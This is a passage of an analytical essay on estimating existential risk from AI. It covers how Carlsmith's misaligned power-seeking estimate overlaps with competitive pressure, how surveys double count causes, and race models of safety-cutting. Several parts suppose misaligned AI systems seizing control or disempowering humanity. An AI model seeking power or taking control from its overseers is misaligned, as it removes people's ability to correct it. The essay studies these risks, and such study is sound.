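Even for misaligned power-seeking, the 5% is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises were false. A laboratory might lose control of a system it never meant to release, or researchers might build a dangerous one out of curiosity. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In the *Draft report* thread, he doubted that they made up more than about half of the risk. Another commenter there asked about a reckless teenager who builds a misaligned system in a basement, in a world where society generally finds alignment easy. That catastrophe would not require competitive pressure, but it would fall outside the premises, because one of them is that alignment is hard.

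### Competition inside the 5%

Carlsmith's reasons for his probabilities show that competition is part of the risk he estimates. Someone who read only his six premises might conclude that it was a separate risk, because none of them mentions rivals.

Much of the report is about why anyone would release a system that will later turn against people. Developers may want profit and prestige, but they may also want to keep up with a competitor or release a system before someone else releases a comparable one. Work on alignment takes time away from making a system more capable, so a developer that would have been careful with a secure lead may accept more risk when rivals are close. Those rivals then have a reason to accept more risk too, which increases the pressure on the first developer.

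Carlsmith compares the situation to a laboratory that has engineered chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they do not care about being helpful and would take power if it brought them more food or entertainment. Even people who knew this would find it hard not to use the chimpanzees, because anyone who refused would lose elections and fall behind in business and war.

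Competition has the least direct effect on the premise about incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith bases his 80% mainly on how useful planning and strategic awareness would be, but their uses include business and military strategy, which matter most to people who have rivals. For the premise about misaligned systems that look attractive to deploy, he lists "dysfunctional competitive dynamics" among the reasons people might knowingly release a system they do not trust. For the premise about a trillion dollars of damage, he expects the less responsible developers to go first and others to feel pressure to follow so that they are not left behind.

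Competition could also make it harder to regain control afterwards. If a safe method costs more or reduces performance, developers who use it fall behind those who don't. This would also affect people trying to use well-behaved systems to contain badly behaved ones.

Carlsmith does not assume that a race must ruin safety. Drug companies also compete to be first, and he suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have kept their safety standards high enough. He told commenters that the effect of competition on AI had come to seem a "knottier and more empirical question" than his earlier, abstract arguments implied. His probabilities already include whatever weight he gives to competition.

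Carlsmith's appendix contains a version of the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This version omits the premise about incentives. Carlsmith allows for it by lowering the probability of misaligned systems that look attractive to deploy from 40% to 35%, since fewer people would want to deploy such systems if the incentives were weak. So incentives can affect an estimate even when no premise mentions them.

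Carlsmith does not say how much of the 5% depends on competition. One way to find out would be to ask him to estimate the premises again for a world without competitive pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he lowered the premise about attractive misaligned systems from 40% to 30%, the premise about large-scale damage from 65% to 50%, and the premise about permanent disempowerment from 40% to 30%. The product would fall from 5.1% to 2.2%. Mixed scenarios would then account for about 2.9 of the original 5.1 percentage points by the but-for test, assuming that competition never prevents a catastrophe.

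Another researcher might estimate a 3% chance that competition leads to unsafe deployment and then to catastrophe. Adding this to Carlsmith's 5% would give 8%, but most of the 3% is probably already in the 5%. The unsafe systems that developers rush to deploy are largely the same systems that seek power in his argument. An estimate for wars between states with obedient AI systems would not overlap with the 5%, because his footnote excludes those wars.

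### The objection to narrow definitions

On June 2, 2021, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked Carlsmith to also give his estimates of existential risk from AI as a whole and from all sources. One reason was that people need such figures to decide which risks to work on. Another was that defining "misaligned AI" narrowly moves some of the risk out of that category and into AI risk in general, which lowers the estimate for misaligned AI and may make readers feel safer than they should. Wei Dai also pointed out that some people are more optimistic than others about everything, so comparing the relative sizes of one person's estimates can be more informative than comparing estimates between people.

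Carlsmith did not reply to this comment in the thread, but a month earlier he had answered a related question from Haydn Belfield. Belfield argued that ten of the eleven ways Carlsmith listed for an AI system to gain power would also work for a small group of people with obedient AI. Carlsmith replied that he was worried about misuse too and that the line between the two could get blurry, but that he had wanted to focus on misalignment. He left how to weigh them for another time. He added that a practical difference is that misalignment makes certain kinds of technical work more relevant.

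Wei Dai's objection does not make Carlsmith's 5% wrong, and Carlsmith acknowledges the boundary near the start of his report, where he says there are many other ways to worry about AI. But other people can easily leave out that caveat when they quote the number. Reporting a figure for all AI catastrophes alongside the one for misalignment would help, because the first includes the second and readers can subtract. A forecaster who reports 12% for misalignment and 15% for all AI catastrophes leaves 3% for everything else, while one who reports 4% and 15% leaves 11%. Readers can then see how much risk the misalignment figure leaves out, even if they don't know how the forecaster classifies mixed scenarios.

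### An author who gives two figures

A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book estimates the categories separately, giving a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone and about an 8% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future.

The 2.6% comes from five things that could each prevent a catastrophe. The critic sees a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, and a 70% chance that roughly today's training methods would make such agents safe enough. If those methods fail, the critic sees a 70% chance that researchers solve the problem another way. If that fails too, the critic sees a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the systems down, and a 20% chance that the systems would be unable to kill or disempower everyone. The chance that none of the five happens is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8,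 or about 2.6%.

In the earlier example, a company released its system early because a rival was weeks away, and the misaligned system took control. This catastrophe fits the description of the 2.6%, and the words "in other ways" should keep it out of the 8%. If so, the critic's figure for misalignment includes catastrophes that competition helped cause, just as Carlsmith's does. For example, people might fail to shut a system down after a near miss partly because they fear losing to rivals. The 8% would then cover catastrophes in which AI systems do what someone wants, including deliberate misuse and competition without misalignment. But the critic does not discuss mixed scenarios, and a reader who blames the directors for the hasty release could count the catastrophe in the 8% instead. Either way, the two figures do not show that competition is three times as dangerous as misalignment.

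Carlsmith's original 5% is about twice the critic's 2.6%, and both concern misaligned AI that takes power from humanity. The gap is wider when the estimates assume similar conditions. The critic thinks superintelligent agents are 90% likely, which implies about a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if someone builds them. Carlsmith's nearest equivalent is 10%, which assumes that APS systems are feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them. The comparison is rough because an APS system need not be superintelligent and the critic gives no date for the 2.6%. Still, the unconditional figures are closer largely because Carlsmith gave feasibility and strong incentives together only a 52% chance by 2070.

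One reviewer of Carlsmith's report followed his argument closely and arrived at more than 77%. The reviewer gave 85% to the premise about feasibility, 95% to a premise similar to Carlsmith's about the difficulty of alignment, and 95% to catastrophe if both are true. Because the two estimates cover almost the same event, most of the gap between them is a disagreement about the world. But the reviewer was pessimistic partly because they expected civilization to respond incompetently, so that humanity could fail at alignment even if it were not very hard. Incompetence is different from competitive pressure, but it is another reason not to treat an estimate of the risk from misaligned AI as a measure of technical difficulty alone.

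### When forecasters agree but their numbers differ

Two forecasters who accept every figure in the four-cell example can still report 12% and 4% for misalignment if only the first counts mixed scenarios. They differ only in what they count, so debating the evidence would not change either estimate.

Matching numbers can be just as misleading. Suppose a third forecaster also reports 12% but leaves out mixed scenarios, to which she gives the same 8% as the others. She therefore puts the chance of a catastrophe that requires misalignment at 20%. She is considerably more worried about misaligned systems than the first forecaster, although both report 12%.

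Sometimes an author's explanation doesn't settle where the boundary lies. In the *Draft report* thread, Carlsmith cites Ord's 2020 estimate as 10% by 2100. In *The Precipice*, where the estimate appears, Ord says he has focused on an AI system seizing control because he finds that the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also describes the threats of a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and of deliberate misuse, but it is unclear whether the 10% includes them. If it does, some of it may come from competition without misalignment, and a reader could not treat the whole 10% as an estimate of the risk from misalignment.

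The table applies the five questions to these estimates. "Probably" marks an inference from the author's wording.

| Estimate | Outcome and causes | Period | Conditional on | Mixed scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: about 5%, later above 10% | Existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Nothing | Included if the AI seeks power |
| Ord: 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI; range of causes unclear | By 2100, as Carlsmith cites it | Nothing | Not stated |
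| Bensinger: above 95% | Existential catastrophe brought about by AI | Not stated | Opaque first systems and an intact world order | Not stated |
| Critic of the book: 2.6% | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | Not stated | Nothing | Probably included |
| Same critic: about 8% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI in other ways | "Near future" | Nothing | Probably excluded |

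## How survey questions split or repeat the causes of catastrophe

Carlsmith and the critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book both had room to explain what their numbers meant, but survey respondents usually read one sentence and fill in one box. Whoever writes the question therefore decides, often unintentionally, how to count mixed scenarios.

Survey writers can ask for the total probability of an AI catastrophe, ask about each cause in a separate question, or ask respondents to pick one main cause. A forecaster who believed every figure in the four-cell example would give 15% for the total. If asked about each cause separately, she would give 12% for misalignment and 11% for competition. If asked for the main cause, she would name one, and her answer would leave out the other. All these answers are correct, but a reader can misinterpret them by treating the 15% as a measure of misalignment,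 adding 12% to 11%, or assuming that the share of respondents who chose a cause is that cause's share of the probability.

### What a single overall question leaves out

Early surveys mostly asked for a total. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a survey of 550 people that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014. Respondents from the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, and those in technical AI research put it at around 7%. A total counts each scenario once, so it avoids double counting. But we can't tell from these two totals whether the first group was more worried about misaligned AI, about wars between states with obedient AI, or about everything. Citing the 20% to argue for alignment research therefore assumes that misalignment was the main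 worry.

Totals also depend heavily on how the question is presented. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports two large surveys of AI researchers, cites an extreme case from a related study. College graduates estimated the existential risk from AI in two formats, and their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million in the format that showed them the odds of some unlikely events beforehand.

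### Researchers rated loss of control above AI as a whole

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. In its general question, it asks for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Another version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and a third adds a 100-year limit to the general question.

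| Version | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2022 respondents | 2023 median | 2023 mean | 2023 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances in general | 5% | 15.7% | 149 | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 162 | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

A catastrophe that happens because people cannot control advanced AI is also one that AI advances cause. The figure for loss of control should therefore be no higher than the general figure, but its median was twice as high in both years.

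No respondent saw more than one of these versions, so the different answers do not show that AI researchers contradict themselves. The people who answered the control question may have been more pessimistic by chance, a possibility AI Impacts raised to explain the gap in its 2022 results. It also suggested that people may have found the more specific story easier to believe.

Taken alone, the 2022 difference could reasonably be due to chance. The means differed by 4.8 percentage points, with a standard error (how much the difference would typically vary by luck) of about 2.7 points. In 2023 the difference was smaller, at 3.2 points, but the groups were much larger, so the standard error was only about 1.2 points. If AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, luck would produce a difference at least that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

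Random assignment also means that the groups should have held a similar range of opinions. If every researcher would have given loss of control a probability no higher than the one they would have given AI as a whole, the group asked about loss of control could have given higher answers only by chance. So the 2023 results suggest that at least some researchers would have given the narrower event the higher probability. Many of them would presumably have corrected this if they had seen both versions together.

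A hurried respondent might instead read the control question as conditional, and estimate how likely extinction would be if humans proved unable to control AI. That probability can be higher than the overall risk without contradiction.

Nearly all the 2023 respondents answered another question in addition to one of the three versions, and their answers to it are better evidence of incoherence. They had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% among long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers to the three extinction questions averaged about 16.6%, although extinction or permanent disempowerment is a narrower outcome than "extremely bad". Someone who mainly fears less capable AI could give both answers consistently,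 but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The median answer to the question about outcomes was 5%, the same as for the general question, so the difference comes mostly from people with high estimates.

AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the median answer to the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Portfolio gives a mean of 18.2% for all three versions combined but no separate figure for loss of control, and the combined mean cannot show whether that figure was still higher. In 2023, for example, the control and 100-year versions were five points apart, but together they averaged 16.9%, close to the general version's 16.2%.

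The new median for AI in general is 10%, the same as the old median for loss of control. This match doesn't show that loss of control makes up the entire risk, because the figures come from surveys a year apart and the 2023 general median was 5%.

### Why describing the parts raises the estimate

Psychologists had documented this kind of inconsistency long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. A description's "support" is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s is support and B is the alternative to A, the judged probability of A is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Listing the parts of A tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked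 or makes familiar ones more vivid.

In one experiment, Stanford students considered a person chosen at random from everyone who had died in the United States the previous year. On average, they gave a 58% probability that the person had died of natural causes. They also gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. These three categories cover the same deaths as "natural causes" and do not overlap, so the extra 15 points came entirely from describing the deaths in more detail.

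In the AI Impacts surveys, the estimate for one part was higher than the estimate for the whole. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found much the same result in 1983. They asked one group of students to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people within a year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000. The typical estimate was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake. The earthquake explains how such a flood could happen, much as "inability to control" explains how AI could lead to extinction.

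Conversely, describing the alternatives to a catastrophe in more detail increases s(B) and so lowers the judged probability of the catastrophe. This may partly explain why researchers gave "extremely bad" only 9% when they had to consider several better outcomes at the same time.

Mixed scenarios make the problem worse because they count toward both causes, so the sum is too high even if people judge each cause perfectly. In the experiment on causes of death, the sum was too high only because of how people judged the parts. Suppose that separate questions raise each estimate in the four-cell example by about 26%, as they did in the experiment (73 divided by 58). The 12% for misalignment becomes about 15% and the 11% for competition about 14%, so they add up to 29% instead of the correct 15%. About 8 of the 14 extra points are mixed scenarios counted twice, and about 6 come from the wording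 of the questions. Removing the overlap would still leave a total of about 21%.

A mixed scenario also comes to mind easily under either heading, so one vivid story can raise both estimates.

Probabilities from separate questions can add up to more than 100%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey with repeated rounds, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. They judged that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% probability of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, are far milder than an existential catastrophe. Eighteen probabilities above 10% add up to more than 180%, so these risks cannot all be mutually exclusive. Overlap is expected, since the list includes dangerous capabilities, competitive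 dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. A state that hurried to deploy a dangerous cyberweapon could cause one disaster that belongs under all three. The ratings can still serve their purpose of helping someone decide which risks need attention first.

### Dividing one catastrophe among several scenarios

A survey writer can try to prevent double counting by asking respondents to assume that a catastrophe has happened and then say which scenario caused it. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) did this in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers, most of them at organizations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied.

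The survey described five scenarios. In one, a single superintelligent system takes over. Two others came from an essay by Paul Christiano. In the first, many AI systems seek influence until together they seize control. In the second, society pursues what it can measure, such as profit, until people can no longer steer it toward what they want. The remaining two were a war that AI makes worse and deliberate misuse of AI. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

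No scenario was a clear favorite. The researchers disagreed widely, and most were very unsure of their own answers. They also gave a substantial share to "other scenarios", so they did not think the five descriptions covered every possibility. Competition had no category of its own, although it could contribute to at least four of the five scenarios. A researcher who considered it the main danger had to divide it among the scenarios it might lead to or put it under "other".

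The scenarios also overlapped. AI systems might seek influence during a war between the states that deployed them, and the survey gave no rule for classifying such a case. In a discussion of the results, one co-author acknowledged limitations "especially with regards to the mutual exclusivity of different scenarios" and advised readers to treat the numbers with caution. A commenter complained that one question combined the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little. The co-author thought it reasonable to combine them, because people could have avoided either catastrophe by making different decisions about AI, but agreed that the instructions should have made clear that the question covered both.

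Adding up the median answers can mislead readers even when the scenarios don't overlap. Suppose three researchers each divide 100% among three scenarios. The first gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, the second 10%, 80% and 10%, and the third 10%, 10% and 80%. The median for every scenario is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%, although each researcher's answers add up to 100%. Means add up to 100% whenever each researcher's answers do, and in this example the mean for each scenario is about 33%.

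### Naming one main cause

When respondents may name only one cause, their answers contain no overlapping probabilities to add. The results show the share of respondents who chose each cause, not each cause's share of the risk. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. As Portfolio points out, these results are compatible, since people can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about something else from day to day.

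In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Julian Kauk of the University of Jena asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question, usually five times at each setting. Their median estimate was 10%. The models' estimates varied far less than those of the researchers who answered the same question in 2023. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers.

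Kauk also had each model choose the most likely primary cause from the four sources of risk in Hendrycks and colleagues' taxonomy. In the models' default settings, 88% of the answers were rogue AI, 10% the AI race, 1% organizational risks and almost none malicious use. In the prompt, he warned that "These causes can interact" and told the model to choose the most important driver. He was using the "main driver" rule for assigning labels, but without a method for measuring importance.

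The share of answers that name a cause can differ greatly from the share of risk that depends on it, so multiplying the 10% risk by the 10% of answers doesn't show that the AI race carries a 1% risk. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe the four-cell example. If a catastrophe happens, they think there is a 27% chance that it needed misalignment only, a 20% chance that it needed competition only, and a 53% chance that it needed both (4, 3 and 8 divided by 15). If they consider misalignment the main driver of scenarios that need both, they give it an 80% chance of being the primary cause. All 100 then name misalignment and none name competition, even though 73% of the risk depends on competition. If they instead consider competition the main driver of those scenarios, all 100 name competition, although their beliefs about what could happen are the same.

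The options in the prompt also overlap, because Kauk took their wording from the taxonomy, where the AI race includes the deployment of unsafe AIs. The option for organizational risks includes companies that suppress internal concerns. So the 88% may partly reflect that models tend to label mixed scenarios as rogue AI, and it isn't evidence that competition is unimportant in those scenarios.

The models' agreement is also weak evidence about the world. Kauk cautions that their answers are not independent judgments and probably echo training data, including published polls of experts. In 18% of the explanations, the model referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar authorities. If many models learned from the same articles about the same surveys, treating their answers as separate evidence counts those surveys 241 times.

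### How forecasting questions assign a cause

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100. They gave separate estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and several other sources, and another for all sources together. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% for AI and 1% for all sources together, and the median expert gave 3% and 6%.

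Because the tournament treats AI as a single category, a catastrophe that needs both misaligned AI and competition is counted only once in the AI estimate. But the AI estimate can overlap with the estimates for other sources. In the earlier example of a nuclear first strike between states with obedient AI systems, a judge who looks for the last cause would attribute the deaths to nuclear weapons, while one who applies the but-for test would attribute them to AI as well. Adding the estimates for AI and nuclear weapons avoids double counting only if the rule assigns each catastrophe to a single source.

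Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, has a set of questions called the Ragnarök series. The main question asks whether a catastrophe will reduce the world's population by at least 10% within five years. Others ask whether such a catastrophe, if it happens, will be due to a particular cause, and the AI question describes that cause as "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". This wording clearly covers a system that disobeys its owners, but it may not cover a war between states whose systems all worked as intended, even if competition over AI was a major cause of the war. A reader who treats this question as a measure of all danger from AI could therefore miss part of the risk from competition.

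Neither the tournament nor the Metaculus series divides AI catastrophes between misalignment and competition, so neither can show how much of the risk comes from each.

### Asking for the total, then the cells

A survey writer can avoid most of these errors by first asking for the total probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by a fixed date. Respondents then imagine that the catastrophe has happened and answer two questions. Would it still have happened if every AI system had pursued what its developers, owners and users intended? Would it still have happened if no company or state had feared losing to rivals? Each combination of answers corresponds to one cell.

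| Still happens if all AI systems are aligned? | Still happens without competitive pressure? | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Misalignment only |
| Yes | No | Competition only |
| No | No | Both |
| Yes | Yes | Neither |

The invented example left out the last cell for simplicity, but a real survey needs it. It would contain most deliberate misuse, as well as cases where a government without rivals uses obedient AI to neglect its citizens. It would also contain any catastrophe that either misalignment or competition could have caused without the other.

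Respondents give a probability for each cell and compare the sum with their total. If someone first puts the total at 10% and then gives 4% to misalignment only, 2% to competition only, 7% to both and 2% to neither, the cells add up to 15%. Support theory predicts this mismatch but doesn't show which number is closer to the truth. The 15% may be too high because listing the cells made unlikely stories seem vivid, or the 10% may have been too low because the respondent had forgotten a real danger until the list reminded them of it. The survey should therefore show the respondent the mismatch and ask which numbers to change. Software could restore the 10% by shrinking every cell by a third, but that would assume that the first answer was better.

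Once the answers agree, and if the respondent keeps the 15%, the survey can report 11% for catastrophes that need misalignment, 9% for those that need competition, and the 7% counted in both. For the whole group it should report means, because the cell means add up to the mean total and the medians may not.

This design requires more work from respondents. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey responded, and a longer set of questions about imaginary pasts might deter more of them. As a compromise, the organizers could ask everyone for the total and give the cell questions to a random half, who could then revise their totals. If that half has a noticeably higher mean, the organizers will know roughly how much the list of causes changed people's estimates.

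## Judging how far the two risks rise and fall together

A survey that gives mixed scenarios their own category avoids counting them twice. But separate catastrophes can still share a cause, as the takeover and the nuclear war did in the earlier example of two rival states. New information about that cause then changes the probability of both.

### Causes that raise both risks

Rivalry is the most obvious shared cause. It pushes companies to skip tests, which makes a misaligned system more likely to reach customers. It also pushes states to automate their air defenses, because people may react too slowly, and that makes an accidental war more likely.

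Some experimental evidence suggests that being in a race changes how people treat safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain these choices. This is modest evidence about companies, since losing a game matters much less than losing a business.

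The size of the "safety tax" also affects both risks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses this tax, which is whatever developers give up to make a system safe, usually some of its performance. The paper points out that the world could avoid catastrophe by building only systems as weak as those of 2010, but the tax would be so high that many developers would refuse to accept it. If a safe system performs 2% worse than an unsafe one, a company can probably use it and keep its customers. If it performs 40% worse, a rival that skips the safety work gains a large advantage, and everyone else feels more pressure to skip it too. A discovery that the tax is large should therefore raise estimates of both risks.

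Fast technical progress leaves engineers less time to find faults and governments less time to negotiate limits on military AI. Weak government also raises both risks, because officials who cannot inspect an AI laboratory probably cannot enforce an agreement between rival laboratories.

Developers can be careless even without rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: developers prefer rewards sooner, they do not bear all the harm they might cause, and they want to win the contest. An impatient company with no competitors could still release a system too early. A forecaster imagining a world without competitive pressure should therefore still assume some carelessness.

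### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, describe how rivalry could reduce safety even if every team understands the danger. Their model, which appeared in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016, has five variables:

- n is the number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI system.
- c is a team's capability, which the model draws at random from 0 to µ, with every value equally likely.
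- µ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on precautions.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

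Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The calculation is easiest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team, so it gains about εse/µ. Its own system also becomes more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is about ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

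With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, that probability rises to 80%. Each of the five wins less often, so it bears less of the danger its own shortcuts create, but a shortcut improves its chances of winning just as much as before.

The teams would all do better on average if they could agree to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, calculates a team's expected payoff by multiplying its chance of winning by the expected level of safety. For five teams at full enmity, the payoff is 1/5 × 0.2, or 0.04. If all five chose total safety, it would be 0.2, but any one of them could then gain by cutting corners alone.

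Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. The table uses the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
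| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, because it expects to lose otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, how safely the leader acts depends on the size of its lead. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, just enough to stop the second team from trying to overtake it.

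Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that teams choose their safety level once, that they all feel the same enmity, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone.

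In the model, a lone team would have no reason to choose anything less than total safety, so every disaster requires competition. If the disaster consists of a misaligned system taking control, it also requires misalignment and is a mixed scenario. Someone who adds the model's risk to an estimate of misalignment risk would probably be counting the same catastrophe twice. Showing that separate catastrophes are dependent requires a further assumption, for instance that enmity between states also makes war between them more likely.

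### When the best team can lose

In the original model, the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete, and each one's performance k is its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m measures how decisive a small lead is. When m is 0, each state has a 50% chance. If one state leads by 0.1, it has about a 65% chance when m is 6 and more than a 99% chance when m is 60.

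This changes a result about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues had found that, when enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities can be more dangerous than private knowledge, because teams that discover they are close will cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this happens only in very decisive races. In the case they plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6. Cutting safety then improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, so close rivals have less reason to do it, and teams that find they are far apart compete less. Someone using the original model might advise AI companies to keep their progress secret, whereas the later model supports openness if luck matters enough.

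Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the missile race of the late 1950s as an example of what secrecy can do. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built intercontinental missiles in a hurry. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, states invest less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution while its rival shares the benefit.

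### Causes that move the risks apart

An early takeover would prevent people from gradually losing their influence through competition. If a misaligned system seizes control in 2035, companies and governments cannot spend the following decades competing until people have no influence left. A higher chance of early takeover therefore lowers the chance that people gradually lose all influence this way, even if competition is equally intense.

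A single dominant developer could also make a catastrophe caused by competition less likely while making a takeover by one misaligned system more likely. With no close rival, the developer has less reason to rush, and states have less reason to fear that another country's AI will overtake theirs. But if the developer's system is misaligned, there may be no comparable system able to resist it. This increase in takeover risk is far from certain, because the developer could use its lead to test the system properly.

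A developer's lead also affects the developers trailing it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, finds that a trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report from related work that a larger gap between rivals reduces risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high. Dominance may therefore reduce risk in a commercial race but increase it in a bitter military one.

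Success at alignment could increase some competitive risks, because people will hand more work to software that they trust to follow instructions. If developers could make software dependably obedient at low cost, a takeover would be less likely, but the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen faster.

Fear of a disaster can also weaken a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care only about profit, so this gives them a reason to avoid a disaster.

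The outcome depends on the effective hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's term for the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as profitable as it is in the model. In one numerical example, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate 2, each unit of its rival's lowers them at rate 1, and safety advances at half a firm's top speed. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, racing regardless of the danger is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not.

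More dangerous technology can therefore lead to less racing, so danger and rivalry do not always increase together. But this requires firms to recognize the danger. If safety research is already too far behind, the leader would lose so much by waiting for it that it races anyway. Secrecy can also undermine restraint in the middle range, because a firm that develops in private can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

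On balance, the two risks probably rise together over the next few years, because a fierce race puts pressure on every developer at once. One catastrophe can prevent another, but only after the first has begun, and fear slows firms only if they see the danger in time. The direction is harder to judge over several decades.

### What AI companies did in 2026

Two leading AI companies changed their safety plans in 2026, in ways that suggest different conclusions about rivalry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends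 for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

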